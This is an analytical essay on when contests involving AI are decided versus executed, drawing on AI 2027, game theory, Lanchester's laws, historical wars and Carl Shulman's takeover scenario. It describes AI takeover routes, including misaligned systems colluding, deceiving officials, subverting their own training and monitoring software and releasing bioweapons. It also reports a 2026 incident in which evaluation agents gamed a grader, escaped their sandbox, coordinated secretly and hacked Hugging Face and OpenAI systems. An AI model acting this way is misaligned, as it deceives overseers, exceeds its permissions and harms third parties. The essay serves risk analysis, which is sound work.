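# Decided fast, executed slowly: conflict among AI systems and the leverage left to people

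## The difference between deciding a contest and carrying it out

A contest over power is decided when one side gains a position from which the other cannot recover. Somebody must then do the physical work of turning that position into control, such as moving soldiers, building factories and replacing officials. Writers on AI risk and AI strategy distinguish these two stages because advanced AI may speed up the first much more than the second. Software can copy itself, break into a network or move money in minutes or hours, but a factory still takes months or years to build. A contest that involves advanced AI might therefore be decided well before anyone can see a result.

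An election shows both parts. When the polls close, the ballots in the boxes determine the winner, although nobody has counted them. That moment is the **decision point**, after which the losing side can no longer change who wins, even if nothing visible has happened yet. **Execution** is the physical work that turns a won position into control, which here means counting the votes, swearing in the new government and moving its staff into the ministries. The **interval** is the time between the decision point and the end of execution, in this case some weeks.

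The closing of the polls decides an election only because soldiers, judges and clerks go along with the count. If the outgoing president can stay in office by sending troops to stop the count, the contest was still open when the polls closed. Calling a moment the decision point is therefore a claim about everything that could still happen afterwards, and that claim can be wrong.

### Advantage and lock-in

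In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a **decisive strategic advantage** as a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The stricter definition is closer to the point at which a contest is decided, because an opponent that still has an effective move has not yet lost.

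Bostrom kept the advantage separate from the willingness to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires the holder to have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. A weapon does little to decide a contest if its owner would never use it, even in retaliation. Pimpale's closest historical case is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for preventive war, which means attacking now because you expect to be weaker later. Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people who would die, the Soviet Union built its own bombers and missiles, and the opportunity gradually disappeared.

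The American monopoly never became **lock-in**, a situation that the actors who dislike it can no longer reverse. Eli Lifland, a forecaster interviewed in AXRP's *50* (2026), uses "lock-in moment" slightly differently, to mean the point in a fast AI takeoff when one actor could take over the world if it wanted to, or a small set of actors controls what happens next. Any number of AI systems might come later, but the future would depend on what those few chose. They could still choose to share power, so Lifland's moment is more like a decision point than a finished lock-in.

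### The point of no return

The distinction came into AI writing as career advice. People who wanted to work on AI risk were asking how many years remained before AI took over, because a plan that takes fifteen years to work is no use if takeover comes in ten. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that they should instead count the years to the **point of no return**, the day people lose the ability to reduce AI risk significantly. He thought this might come years before takeover as most people picture it, with AI in firm political control, giving orders and holding a monopoly on violence.

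Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI agent that it still keeps confined. Nobody knows how to align it (to make it pursue the goals its makers intend), other developers will soon build and release their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose the ones they release. Even if conquering the world then takes years, he wrote, "it's already game over." In the second, weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is not yet good at much besides persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public life so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

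Only the case of the confined superhuman agent leads to something like a contest with a winner. Where profit or propaganda has closed off the options, people have lost the political means to act without any AI system having beaten them. A point of no return can therefore come before any decision point. When it comes also depends on whose abilities we measure. Kokotajlo wrote from the standpoint of the small group of people who work on reducing AI risk, and a head of government might keep options that they had lost. He added that influence might drain away over several years, and that this might already have begun.

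Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had already made a similar point about existential risk in general in a podcast interview, *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord put the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential this century at one in six. That figure included cases such as climate damage that arrives later but can no longer be prevented. With an asteroid, by his definition, the existential catastrophe happens on the last date when people could have launched a deflection mission or started to store enough food, even though everyone is still alive then.

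The comparison with an asteroid is weaker than it looks, because an AI system with no factories of its own depends on people for electricity, chips, repairs and manual labor. An asteroid needs nothing from the people it will hit, and once it is too late to launch a deflection mission, the remaining flight time only delays the impact.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that economic growth, which several forecasters use to define their AI milestones, may speed up too late to warn anyone of a point of no return. Both would be effects of AI capabilities, but he saw no reason to expect them to follow after the same delay. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design new products, test them and build the plants to make them. Meanwhile, a single highly capable system that costs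 a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. It would not have to govern. Once it had neutralised the people who might stop it, delay would work in its favour. Kokotajlo thought this might take little more than reassuring officials who were already hearing the same reassurance from respected humans.

Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The case supports the claim that power can shift before growth does. It is weaker evidence for a gap between deciding a contest and carrying it out, because by 1700 Europeans had already carried out a lot of their conquest with ships, forts and armies. Kokotajlo warned against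 relying heavily on the analogy, and he allowed that the point of no return might come at the same time as the acceleration in growth, or years after it.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

Five years later, Kokotajlo was lead author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 that follows such an interval from beginning to end. The story has two endings, which split in October 2027. People keep control in the "slowdown" ending, and the interval occurs in the "race" ending.

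By October 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Staff have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, many of them for hours every day. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

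Nothing that happens that month would be reported as a defeat. The economy is booming and the public mood is good. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still likely shut it down, so it keeps giving excellent advice and gaining influence. Dependence then removes that option, as officials come to feel they cannot work without it and the people who would argue for switching it off lose their audience.

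Execution takes the next two and a half years. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, free of red tape, where AI acts as central planner. People build the first factories there. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs come for the pay. Agent-5 instructs the workers in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The factories produce robots, reaching a million a month by the end of the year, and the robots help build more factories. Forecasters use the term **industrial explosion** for the rapid growth of physical output once automated factories can build more automated factories.

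In 2029 the two countries end their arms build-up and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which officially serves both nations. The deal is a sham, because the AIs had reached their own understanding the year before and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, so it can expand only into the places where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

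In the scenario, the system wins in 2027 but waits until 2030 because it is cautious and each month of consolidation improves its odds. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told AXRP that the AI loses very little by waiting, since it considers the risk that people will take back control extremely low. Waiting gives it time to become a **self-sufficient AI**, with the mines, factories, power plants and robots it needs to maintain and expand itself without people. Lifland granted that it might be odd for an AI to be sure of its hold over people but not yet of its own base, and said he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing. The two and a half years are best read more as a choice made for the story than as an estimate.

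For much of that interval, then, the winner depends on the losers. If the construction workers had walked off in early 2028, or either government had closed its zones, the build-up there would have slowed or stopped. AI 2027 nonetheless treats people as finished on political grounds: by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and nobody with the power to order a halt wants to. A reader who doubts that an AI could capture institutions so completely within a few months should also doubt that December 2027 was a decision point.

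The authors are unsure of many of the details. Lifland told AXRP that, as he recalled, they had given the AI's particular goals a likelihood of maybe 10 or 20 percent, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under half. A note they later added to *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI of general human ability, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that codes as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply, was 2030.

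Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Slower progress delays the scenario's events, but it leaves open whether the contest would still be decided before the factories were built.

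### Who is fighting whom

The race ending combines a contest between states, a contest between AI systems, and a contest between AI systems and people. The interval between deciding a contest and carrying it out works differently in each.

A state that falls behind a rival still has its army, and perhaps its nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could produce new weapons and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes sweeping advantages from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals subject to one state's will. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure would bring sweeping advantages but leave the rival's nuclear deterrent standing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise holds that, for a decisive advantage, superintelligent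 AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If the technology instead spread gradually through economies, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, the leading state might never achieve this.

Pimpale lists missile defences and shelters for the population among the ways to defeat retaliation. Because these have to be built, some of the slow physical work in a contest between nuclear powers may have to come before the decision point.

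Rival AI systems could settle a contest by agreement, as the American and Chinese systems do in the scenario, and people might not learn that the systems had negotiated. Kokotajlo doubted that this rivalry would protect people, since unaligned systems would share an interest in neutralising human safety advocates, and European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other. Lifland was less sure. He told AXRP that misaligned AIs from several companies could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were, but also that other companies' systems could help to watch for rogue ones. If some of those systems were aligned, people would have capable allies in the interval between the decision and its execution.

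In a contest between AI and people, the losing side starts out with nearly all the physical resources. People run the power stations, own the land and supply the labour, and the researcher Carl Shulman has described how they might lose control of the software first and of the physical world only later. In principle, they could withhold a great deal. But **leverage** is the ability to change the outcome, or its terms, by an action one can actually take. In the race ending, people keep the power stations for months but have no leverage, because they do not know they have lost and are asking the winner for advice. Does the slowness of factories give people an opportunity or only a delay?

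## How to tell whether an outcome is already fixed

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a strict test of whether a contest is already decided. It is decided for side A if A has a single strategy that wins against everything side B can do. A strategy here means a complete plan, with a reply ready for whatever happens. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw can be beaten, but no single throw beats all three, so neither player can be sure of winning in advance.

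A smuggler's boat is 30 kilometres from the only harbour on a coast, and a patrol boat is 29 kilometres from it in the other direction. Both have the same top speed. The patrol boat can reach the harbour mouth first and wait, so the smuggler cannot get in on any course. This is already true while both boats are far out at sea and neither crew has seen the other. If the patrol boat had started two kilometres further away, the smuggler could have got there first.

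Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, worked out the general theory of such chases. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* dates his first paper on them to November 1951, but he published the theory only inside RAND until 1965. In *Differential Games II*, Isaacs (1954) defined a differential game, a contest in which both sides steer continuously and equations describe how the position changes. In his best-known example, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more sharply. As Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia explain in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020), the problem is to determine when the driver can guarantee a catch and when the pedestrian can be sure of dodging the car forever.

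A boundary called the barrier separates the positions from which the driver can force a catch from those where the pedestrian can always escape. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) states that in a similar game between a gun turret and its attackers, the side whose region the game is in has a strategy to win. For a game with three pursuers and one evader, all equally fast, *Construction of the Barrier for Reach-Avoid Differential Games in Three-Dimensional Space* (Yan, Shi and Zhong, 2019) derives a formula for the barrier that predicts the winner before anyone moves.

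The test's great attraction is that it assumes nothing about how the opponent will behave. But applying it requires knowing what the opponent is able to do, and its basic form assumes that both sides know this too. If the patrol crew does not know how fast the smuggler's boat is, it may be winning without being able to tell. Weintraub and colleagues note that Isaacs called games with restricted information "the most vital area for future research".

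### Chess positions won hundreds of moves ahead

A chess game can be decided long before it visibly ends. Computers have solved endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, by working backwards. The program starts with all the positions in which White has checkmated Black. It adds those in which White can checkmate in one move, then those in which every Black move leads to a position already on the list, and so on. White can win from any position on the list, whatever Black does. The finished list, called a tablebase, also gives the number of moves the win takes if both sides play perfectly.

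According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest forced mate takes 115 moves with five pieces on the board, 262 with six and 549 with seven. In one seven-piece ending, described in Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each player, before the winner makes the first decisive capture. A spectator counting pieces would see no change until then.

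Most wins are far shorter than these records. A king and queen need at most ten moves to mate a lone king. The record also doesn't keep doubling. With eight pieces, the longest win that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found in endings without pawns was 584 moves, counted to the point where the win becomes simpler. Enthusiasts had expected wins of more than 1,000 moves.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked in 1913 how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win. As *Cops and Robbers, Game Theory and Zermelo's Early Results* (2014) recounts, he claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. Dénes König found a gap in his argument and proved the claim with a more general theorem. That limit is enormous for chess, but it means the losing player cannot delay defeat forever.

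A better-known result is Zermelo's theorem. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) proves that in a game like chess, either one player has a winning strategy or the other has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. So every chess position, including the starting one, is already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody knows which is true of the starting position. In this strict sense, the result of a game between two beginners is fixed before it starts, but knowing this doesn't help predict who will win.

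Unlike a chess position, a war may have no outcome that is fixed under perfect play. Both sides move at once, hide their plans and depend partly on luck, so possibly neither has a strategy that guarantees anything.

A chess win also depends on the rules that the programmers assumed. In tournaments a player can usually claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after seventy-five the game is drawn automatically. Many of the longest wins therefore can't be forced in a tournament. Valery Golubenko describes an example from the Estonian team championship in early 2026 in *A Game That Outlasted the Day (3)* (2026). From move 88 he had a queen and a pawn against a queen. He later checked the moves against a tablebase and found that the position had been a theoretical draw until move 149, except at moves 125 and 126, when his opponent's mistake gave him a forced win. When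 the seventy-five-move rule ended the game at move 228, he had a forced mate in 39.

### What people usually mean by "it was already over"

People seldom mean anything this strict when they say a contest was already over. Often they mean the loser could still have won but probably would not have, like a football team three goals down with ten minutes to play. At other times the loser had a way out but failed to see it.

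Some of the best chess players in history have lost or drawn games in this second way. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov had only one move that would have drawn against Anatoly Karpov. He missed it and lost. According to Lichess' *Op1*, which introduces a tablebase for some eight-piece endings, it took about thirty years to establish that this was the only drawing move. Tigran Petrosian drew from a winning position against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976, and Michael Adams did the same against Hannes Stefansson in 2023. Strong computers can misjudge such positions too. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an ending that is winning for Black but that an engine, searching at full speed without the larger tablebase, rated as only slightly better for Black.

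All these players could see the whole board, with eight or nine pieces left on it. Somebody judging a war in progress knows much less. The examples also show a gap in the strict test, which establishes what a side can force but not whether that side will manage to do it. A position that a perfect player would always win may be a toss-up for an ordinary one, so the decision point depends partly on how competent the winner is.

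What the losing side should do depends on which meaning is correct. If it could still win but probably won't, it should take risks it would normally avoid, because playing safe leads to defeat. If it may have overlooked something, it should spend the remaining time looking for it. Only a side that has lost in the strict sense can do nothing within the contest as it stands, and it may still get outside help or bargain over the terms.

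By this standard, most claims that an AI has already won are only claims that it will probably win. In *AI 2027*, people could probably still win in December 2027 by shutting down Agent-5, but they do not know that they need to. Lifland's point that the AI risks little by waiting is also about probability.

Kokotajlo's example of a confined superhuman agent came closer to the strict sense, since he assumed that people had only one possible response to the systems released elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on what else they could do, such as cutting the power to data centres, and the example does not cover each alternative.

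### What waiting costs the losing side

A side that cannot win with what it has may still hope that time will bring help. A simple model of attrition from the First World War shows what the help would have to achieve. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov in Russia developed it independently in 1915 and 1916. It assumes that everyone on both sides can aim at the enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. With forces of size *A* and *B* and equal effectiveness *k*, the losses are:

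dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Suppose *A* starts with 100 units, *B* with 80, and *k* is 0.1 a month. At first *B* loses ten units a month and *A* only eight, so the gap of 20 widens by about two in the first month. The wider gap makes the losses more unequal. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows as e^(kt), so after *t* months it is exactly 20 × e^(0.1t).

The two equations also keep A² − B² constant, which is why the model is called the square law. At the start the difference is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600. When *B* reaches zero, after about 11 months, A² must therefore be 3,600, which leaves *A* with 60 units. *A* started with only a quarter more units than *B*, but it loses 40 while destroying all 80 of *B*'s.

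| Month | Larger force | Smaller force | Reinforcement needed to draw level | Effectiveness needed instead, relative to the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 71 | 38 | 33 | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 54 | over 100 times |

The smaller side would win if it had just over 20 extra units at the start. After five months it would need about 33, nearly as many as it has left. A reserve of 30 units is enough if it arrives within four months, and a reserve of 40 can take almost seven. Steady reinforcements also work if they begin early. Slightly more than two units a month from the first day would stop the gap from growing and eventually win the war, but if they start in month five, it takes more than three a month.

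Better weapons are a poor substitute for numbers in this model, because a side's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units but to the square of their number. At the outset, the smaller side could win if each of its units became about 60 percent more effective than an enemy unit. By month ten, when it has six units against 60, each would have to be more than 100 times as effective as an enemy unit.

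Under the equations, the smaller side cannot win by holding on. Holding on helps only if it gives that side time to gain something the model leaves out, such as an ally, a reserve, a new weapon or a way of fighting that does not expose it to aimed fire. The later this help arrives, the more of it the smaller side needs.

How quickly the smaller side's need for help grows depends on the kind of fighting. When soldiers fight one against one, or fire blindly into an area, each side loses the same number. The gap then stays at 20, and the larger side finishes with 20 units instead of 60. The smaller side needs no more help late in the battle than at the start, provided some of its units survive. Real battles mix the two kinds of fighting, and some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, which would leave the larger side with about 43 units. The square law also does not describe whole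 armies, since much of an army is usually out of range of the enemy. The exact figures are therefore only an illustration. In general, delay adds a lot to the help needed when losing makes a side lose faster, and much less when it does not.

### Three wars

A country's factories can supply the steady reinforcement that the smaller force in the model lacks, but they can also supply it to the side that is already ahead. The war in the Pacific is the usual example. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft and Japan about 28,000. Over the whole of the Second World War, American yards built roughly 34 million tons of merchant shipping and Japanese yards about 4 million. The US Navy commissioned 17 large carriers of the Essex class before Japan surrendered, and it had ordered eleven of them in 1940, the year before Pearl Harbor. Japan completed about seven large carriers after Pearl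 Harbor, most of them in 1944, when it was short of fuel and trained pilots.

Judging by these numbers, the outcome seems to have been settled years before Japan surrendered in 1945. Even if Japan had won the Battle of Midway in June 1942 without losing a ship, the American carrier fleet would probably have overtaken Japan's by 1944. The remaining years look like execution, the time needed to finish ships already on order, crew them and send them across the Pacific.

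But production settled the outcome only if the United States kept fighting. Japan's leaders knew they could not outbuild it. They planned to seize a wide defensive perimeter quickly, inflict heavy losses on any attempt to retake it, and then negotiate a peace that let them keep much of what they had won. This plan depended on American politics, so nobody could prove from aircraft counts that it would fail. But it was unlikely to work, and the attack on Pearl Harbor made it less likely by hardening American opinion against any compromise. Japan had therefore lost in the sense that its plan could still have succeeded but almost certainly would not. By the summer of 1945, its army was preparing to make an invasion so bloody that the Allies would offer better terms, and was no longer trying to win the war.

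In the summer of 1941, many people thought the war between Germany and the Soviet Union was already settled. Germany invaded on 22 June. On 3 July Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign had probably been won within two weeks. In Washington, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had passed on his staff's view that Germany would need one to three months to beat the Soviet Union. In mid-July Hitler ordered arms production to shift from the army to aircraft and submarines, as if the fighting in the east were nearly over.

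Halder had badly miscounted the Soviet divisions. On 11 August he noted that the Germans had expected about 200 and had already identified 360, and that when they destroyed a dozen, the Soviets simply put up another dozen. In Lanchester's terms, the smaller force had a stream of reinforcements that the Germans had left out of their calculation. The Soviets also moved more than 1,500 factories east, out of the invaders' reach. In December the Red Army pushed the Germans back from Moscow.

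Observers misjudged Russia's drive on Kyiv in February 2022 for other reasons. American officials had warned that the city might fall within days. On 26 February, two days into the invasion, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published a commentary celebrating victory, apparently by mistake, and soon took it down. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, Ukrainian forces halted the Russian columns outside it, and by early April Russian troops had left the region. Outsiders knew roughly how many tanks and aircraft each side had, but they were wrong about how hard Ukrainians would fight and how well the Russian army could supply and coordinate a long advance.

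The observers of 1941 and 2022 based their forecasts on force counts and recent military performance, which can at best show what is likely to happen. A forecaster who gave Kyiv a one-in-five chance of holding out was not proved wrong when it did. The mistake was to treat a likely result as already settled and, in Hitler's case, to move resources elsewhere before the outcome was known.

These cases support only limited conclusions. Two of them are famous because the expected winner failed, and in other cases the early verdict was right. On 15 May 1940, five days into the German offensive in the west, the French premier Paul Reynaud telephoned Winston Churchill to say that France was beaten. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The case for production also relies on selected examples. The United States could outproduce North Vietnam by an enormous margin and still did not win the war.

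Hindsight makes this worse, since people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A historian looking back from 1945 can find the causes of Japan's defeat in the shipyard orders of 1940, but if Washington had made peace in 1943, other historians would have traced that outcome to American isolationism. A fairer test would be to collect claims, made during wars, that the outcome was already decided, and count how many proved correct. Three wars are too few to estimate that rate, but they do show that counts of weapons and factories leave out how much a side can still mobilise and whether it is willing to go on.

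### Whether a point of no return exists outside somebody's plan

An objection to Kokotajlo's concept of the point of no return also concerns which moves to count. One reader, commenting on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, complained that the post confused the map with the territory by treating the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it belongs to a planner's model of the world. On this view, asking when it becomes too late makes no sense unless you also say what you might do about it.

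The reader's example was a falling one-kilogram ball, which gains 9.8 metres per second every second. If you can only stop it with a net that holds a momentum of *X* kilogram-metres per second, you have *X*/9.8 seconds. A net that holds 19.6 can stop the ball until two seconds after it starts to fall, and one twice as strong can stop it until four. Because the deadline depends on the net, the reader thought it would be strange to treat the deadline as already fixed and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

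Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", some group of people with a certain amount of influence to lose. The reader objected that an AI takeover would be a physical event that a future historian could date, whereas influence over the future is lost gradually and in countless ways. The reader suggested that some was lost when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. On this view, someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think that most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo answered that his definition ruled this out, because it puts the point of no return at the time when people will have lost most of the influence they have now.

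Another commenter pointed out that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the code of a safe superintelligence, even though nobody knows what that code is. The same problem arose on a far smaller scale with Kasparov's missed move. The strict test therefore needs some limit on the moves it counts, because a move that nobody could find in time gives the losing side no leverage.

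The objection does show that no single date holds for everyone, because the date at which an outcome becomes fixed depends on who is losing, what they are able to do and what would count as a win. Once those are specified, the date is a physical fact, and two people who disagree about it can calculate it. Anyone who claims that a contest is decided therefore has to state all three, so that other people can check the claim. They also have to show that every available move fails, while a critic needs to find only one that works.

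We can also choose which net to buy if we give each net its own deadline. Suppose the weak net takes one second to fetch and the strong one takes five. If the weak net is then in place with a second to spare and the strong one is a second late, the weak one is the better choice. Similarly, for Lanchester's reserves, 30 units that can arrive in three months are worth more than 40 that need eight.

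In the same way, the scenario's December 2027 cutoff varies with who is acting. A safety researcher outside OpenBrain whom no official consults probably had to act well before then to make a difference. A president who understood what Agent-5 was doing and was willing to order a shutdown might still have had time in early 2028. The construction workers in the special zones might have had even longer, if someone had told them why they should walk out.

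## Cyber attacks that remove control before any visible damage

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 escapes human control mainly by giving advice so good that nobody wants to switch it off. An AI could also escape control by hacking, without persuading anyone, as Carl Shulman described in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He thought the software that restrains an AI was the most important thing to watch, because people might lose control of it without knowing, long before any robots or weapons were involved.

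### Losing the software first

Shulman argued that if an AI can use robots to shoot people in a violent takeover, its training and supervision must have failed earlier. Developers train an AI by scoring what it does and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. Using robots to shoot people would get a very low score.

Those controls all run on computers. One program adjusts the weights, some search them for signs of deception, and others limit what the AI may do on the internet. An AI that took over the computers could change all of these programs. To take over, it might find a flaw in its own servers, or plant one when its developers ask it to write software for the next generation of AI. It would not need to escape, because it would control the machines it was already supposed to run on.

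After that, the people in charge would see whatever the AI chose to show them. Shulman compared this to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts built to impress a visitor. Test results would look good, so companies and governments would keep paying for data centres, chip plants and robots, and more eagerly if they feared a rival. The takeover itself might consist of a largely automated army disobeying an order.

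Patel objected that nobody can say how a much stronger chess program will win, only that it will. Shulman answered that the general pattern is still clear: great players build up a better position and later convert it into checks and captures. In his scenario, control of the servers is the position, and the robots and weapons are the captures. The comparison understates the danger in one respect. A chess player can see the whole board, but the people in Shulman's scenario would have false information about their situation and would be giving their opponent new resources.

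Shulman also explained why the first moves would be in software. A better algorithm speeds up every chip already in use, while a better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the new chips. An AI with great ability but few physical possessions will therefore prefer attacks that depend on knowledge, most clearly cyber attacks. He added biological weapons, which need far less equipment than nuclear ones.

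But he conceded that people could still destroy the servers, at least until the AI either controlled society or had infrastructure that could survive without people. Large data centres are easy to find, so he thought an AI would be most vulnerable at the beginning and would probably start in secret. If people did find out, the AI might threaten to release a pathogen to stop them from acting. Control of the servers alone therefore does not pass the strict test of a decided contest, because people can still destroy them, even though they have no reason to while everything looks fine.

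Shulman thought such an AI could fail, and in 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. Until an AI controls its servers, training pushes it to do good work wherever people can judge the result, including when it draws up plans to stop an AI revolt. No human conspiracy has had to work under that condition. His scenario also assumes that the AI systems act together and don't interfere with one another.

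### What the attacker has to achieve

To settle the outcome, the attack has to reach every system that people could use to check on the AI, because a single uncompromised monitor on a separate network could expose the attack. It also has to stay hidden, last through software updates, new hardware and the arrival of new models, and leave the victims with no computer, backup or older copy of the software that they can trust when they rebuild.

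Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how hard it can be to find a clean system. He described a doctored version of the compiler, the program that translates the code people write into code machines run. It put a backdoor in the login program and passed the trick on to every new compiler made with it. Programmers who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong. The lecture described only a demonstration, although Patel told his listeners that Thompson had given himself access to every Unix machine.

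The engineer David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence: rebuild the suspect compiler with an unrelated one and compare the results. The comparison exposes the trick if the unrelated compiler does not contain it, so one independent tool can be enough. Shulman's scenario is worse than Thompson's because AI systems would have designed the new software and made it vulnerable from the bottom up. People would need a tool that predated the problem or one built by an unrelated AI.

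### When the victim is another AI or another state

A rival AI would be harder to deceive than a human overseer. It could watch its own systems constantly and repair them as fast as the attacker broke them. Storage is cheap, as Shulman pointed out, so its developer could also keep a copy of its weights on a disk with no network connection. The rival could then be restored even if the attacker erased every running copy.

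A stored copy of a model can do nothing without chips. Shulman gave the example of a model with 80 terabytes of weights, at a time when a leading chip held 80 gigabytes in its fast memory. Running a single copy would take about a thousand of those chips. An attacker could win by keeping its rival off the chips for long enough, without touching the stored copy.

The attacking AI could also leave its rival running but alter the rival's goals, or corrupt the software that trains the rival's successor. The rival's developer would then keep building data centres for the attacker and would have no reason to restore an old backup. This would be Shulman's original scenario with another AI added to the victims.

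Rivalry also makes it harder for an AI to wait. Shulman thought some AIs might act early because a newer generation was about to replace them, or because they feared discovery. An AI that acts before its attack has spread widely enough may fail, which would show people what other AIs could be planning.

Hacking could decide a contest between nuclear powers only if it also helped defeat the rival's deterrent. Shulman suggested that AI might analyse sensor data well enough to locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers, so that an attacker could strike them first. The attacker might locate them quickly, but would still need enough missiles already in place to strike them.

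### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI carried out a real attack with some of these features, though they were not trying to take over anything. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, roughly a third of which may be impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

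The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. They believed an automated grader would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first message board to May, when the company was training the main model involved. One team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who handled the next problem never learned its significance. In early July the agents' traffic crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. When security staff rebuilt the service, they wiped the message board without understanding what it was. OpenAI's timeline records the rebuild on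 8 July, and the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board the same day.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and spread through several of its computer clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI system that separates real warnings from routine alerts. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents they were.

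OpenAI also did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day staff connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had stopped the attack in about two days, but OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own.

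The episode supports Shulman's claim that people can lose control of software without noticing. It also shows that rebuilding a server may not help if the attacker is the program the owner wants to run on it. OpenAI cleaned the service and then restarted its tests with the same model, which soon found another way through.

It also makes Shulman's assumption of cooperation more plausible. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so this is weaker evidence on whether AI systems from different companies would cooperate. Even these copies sometimes hindered each other.

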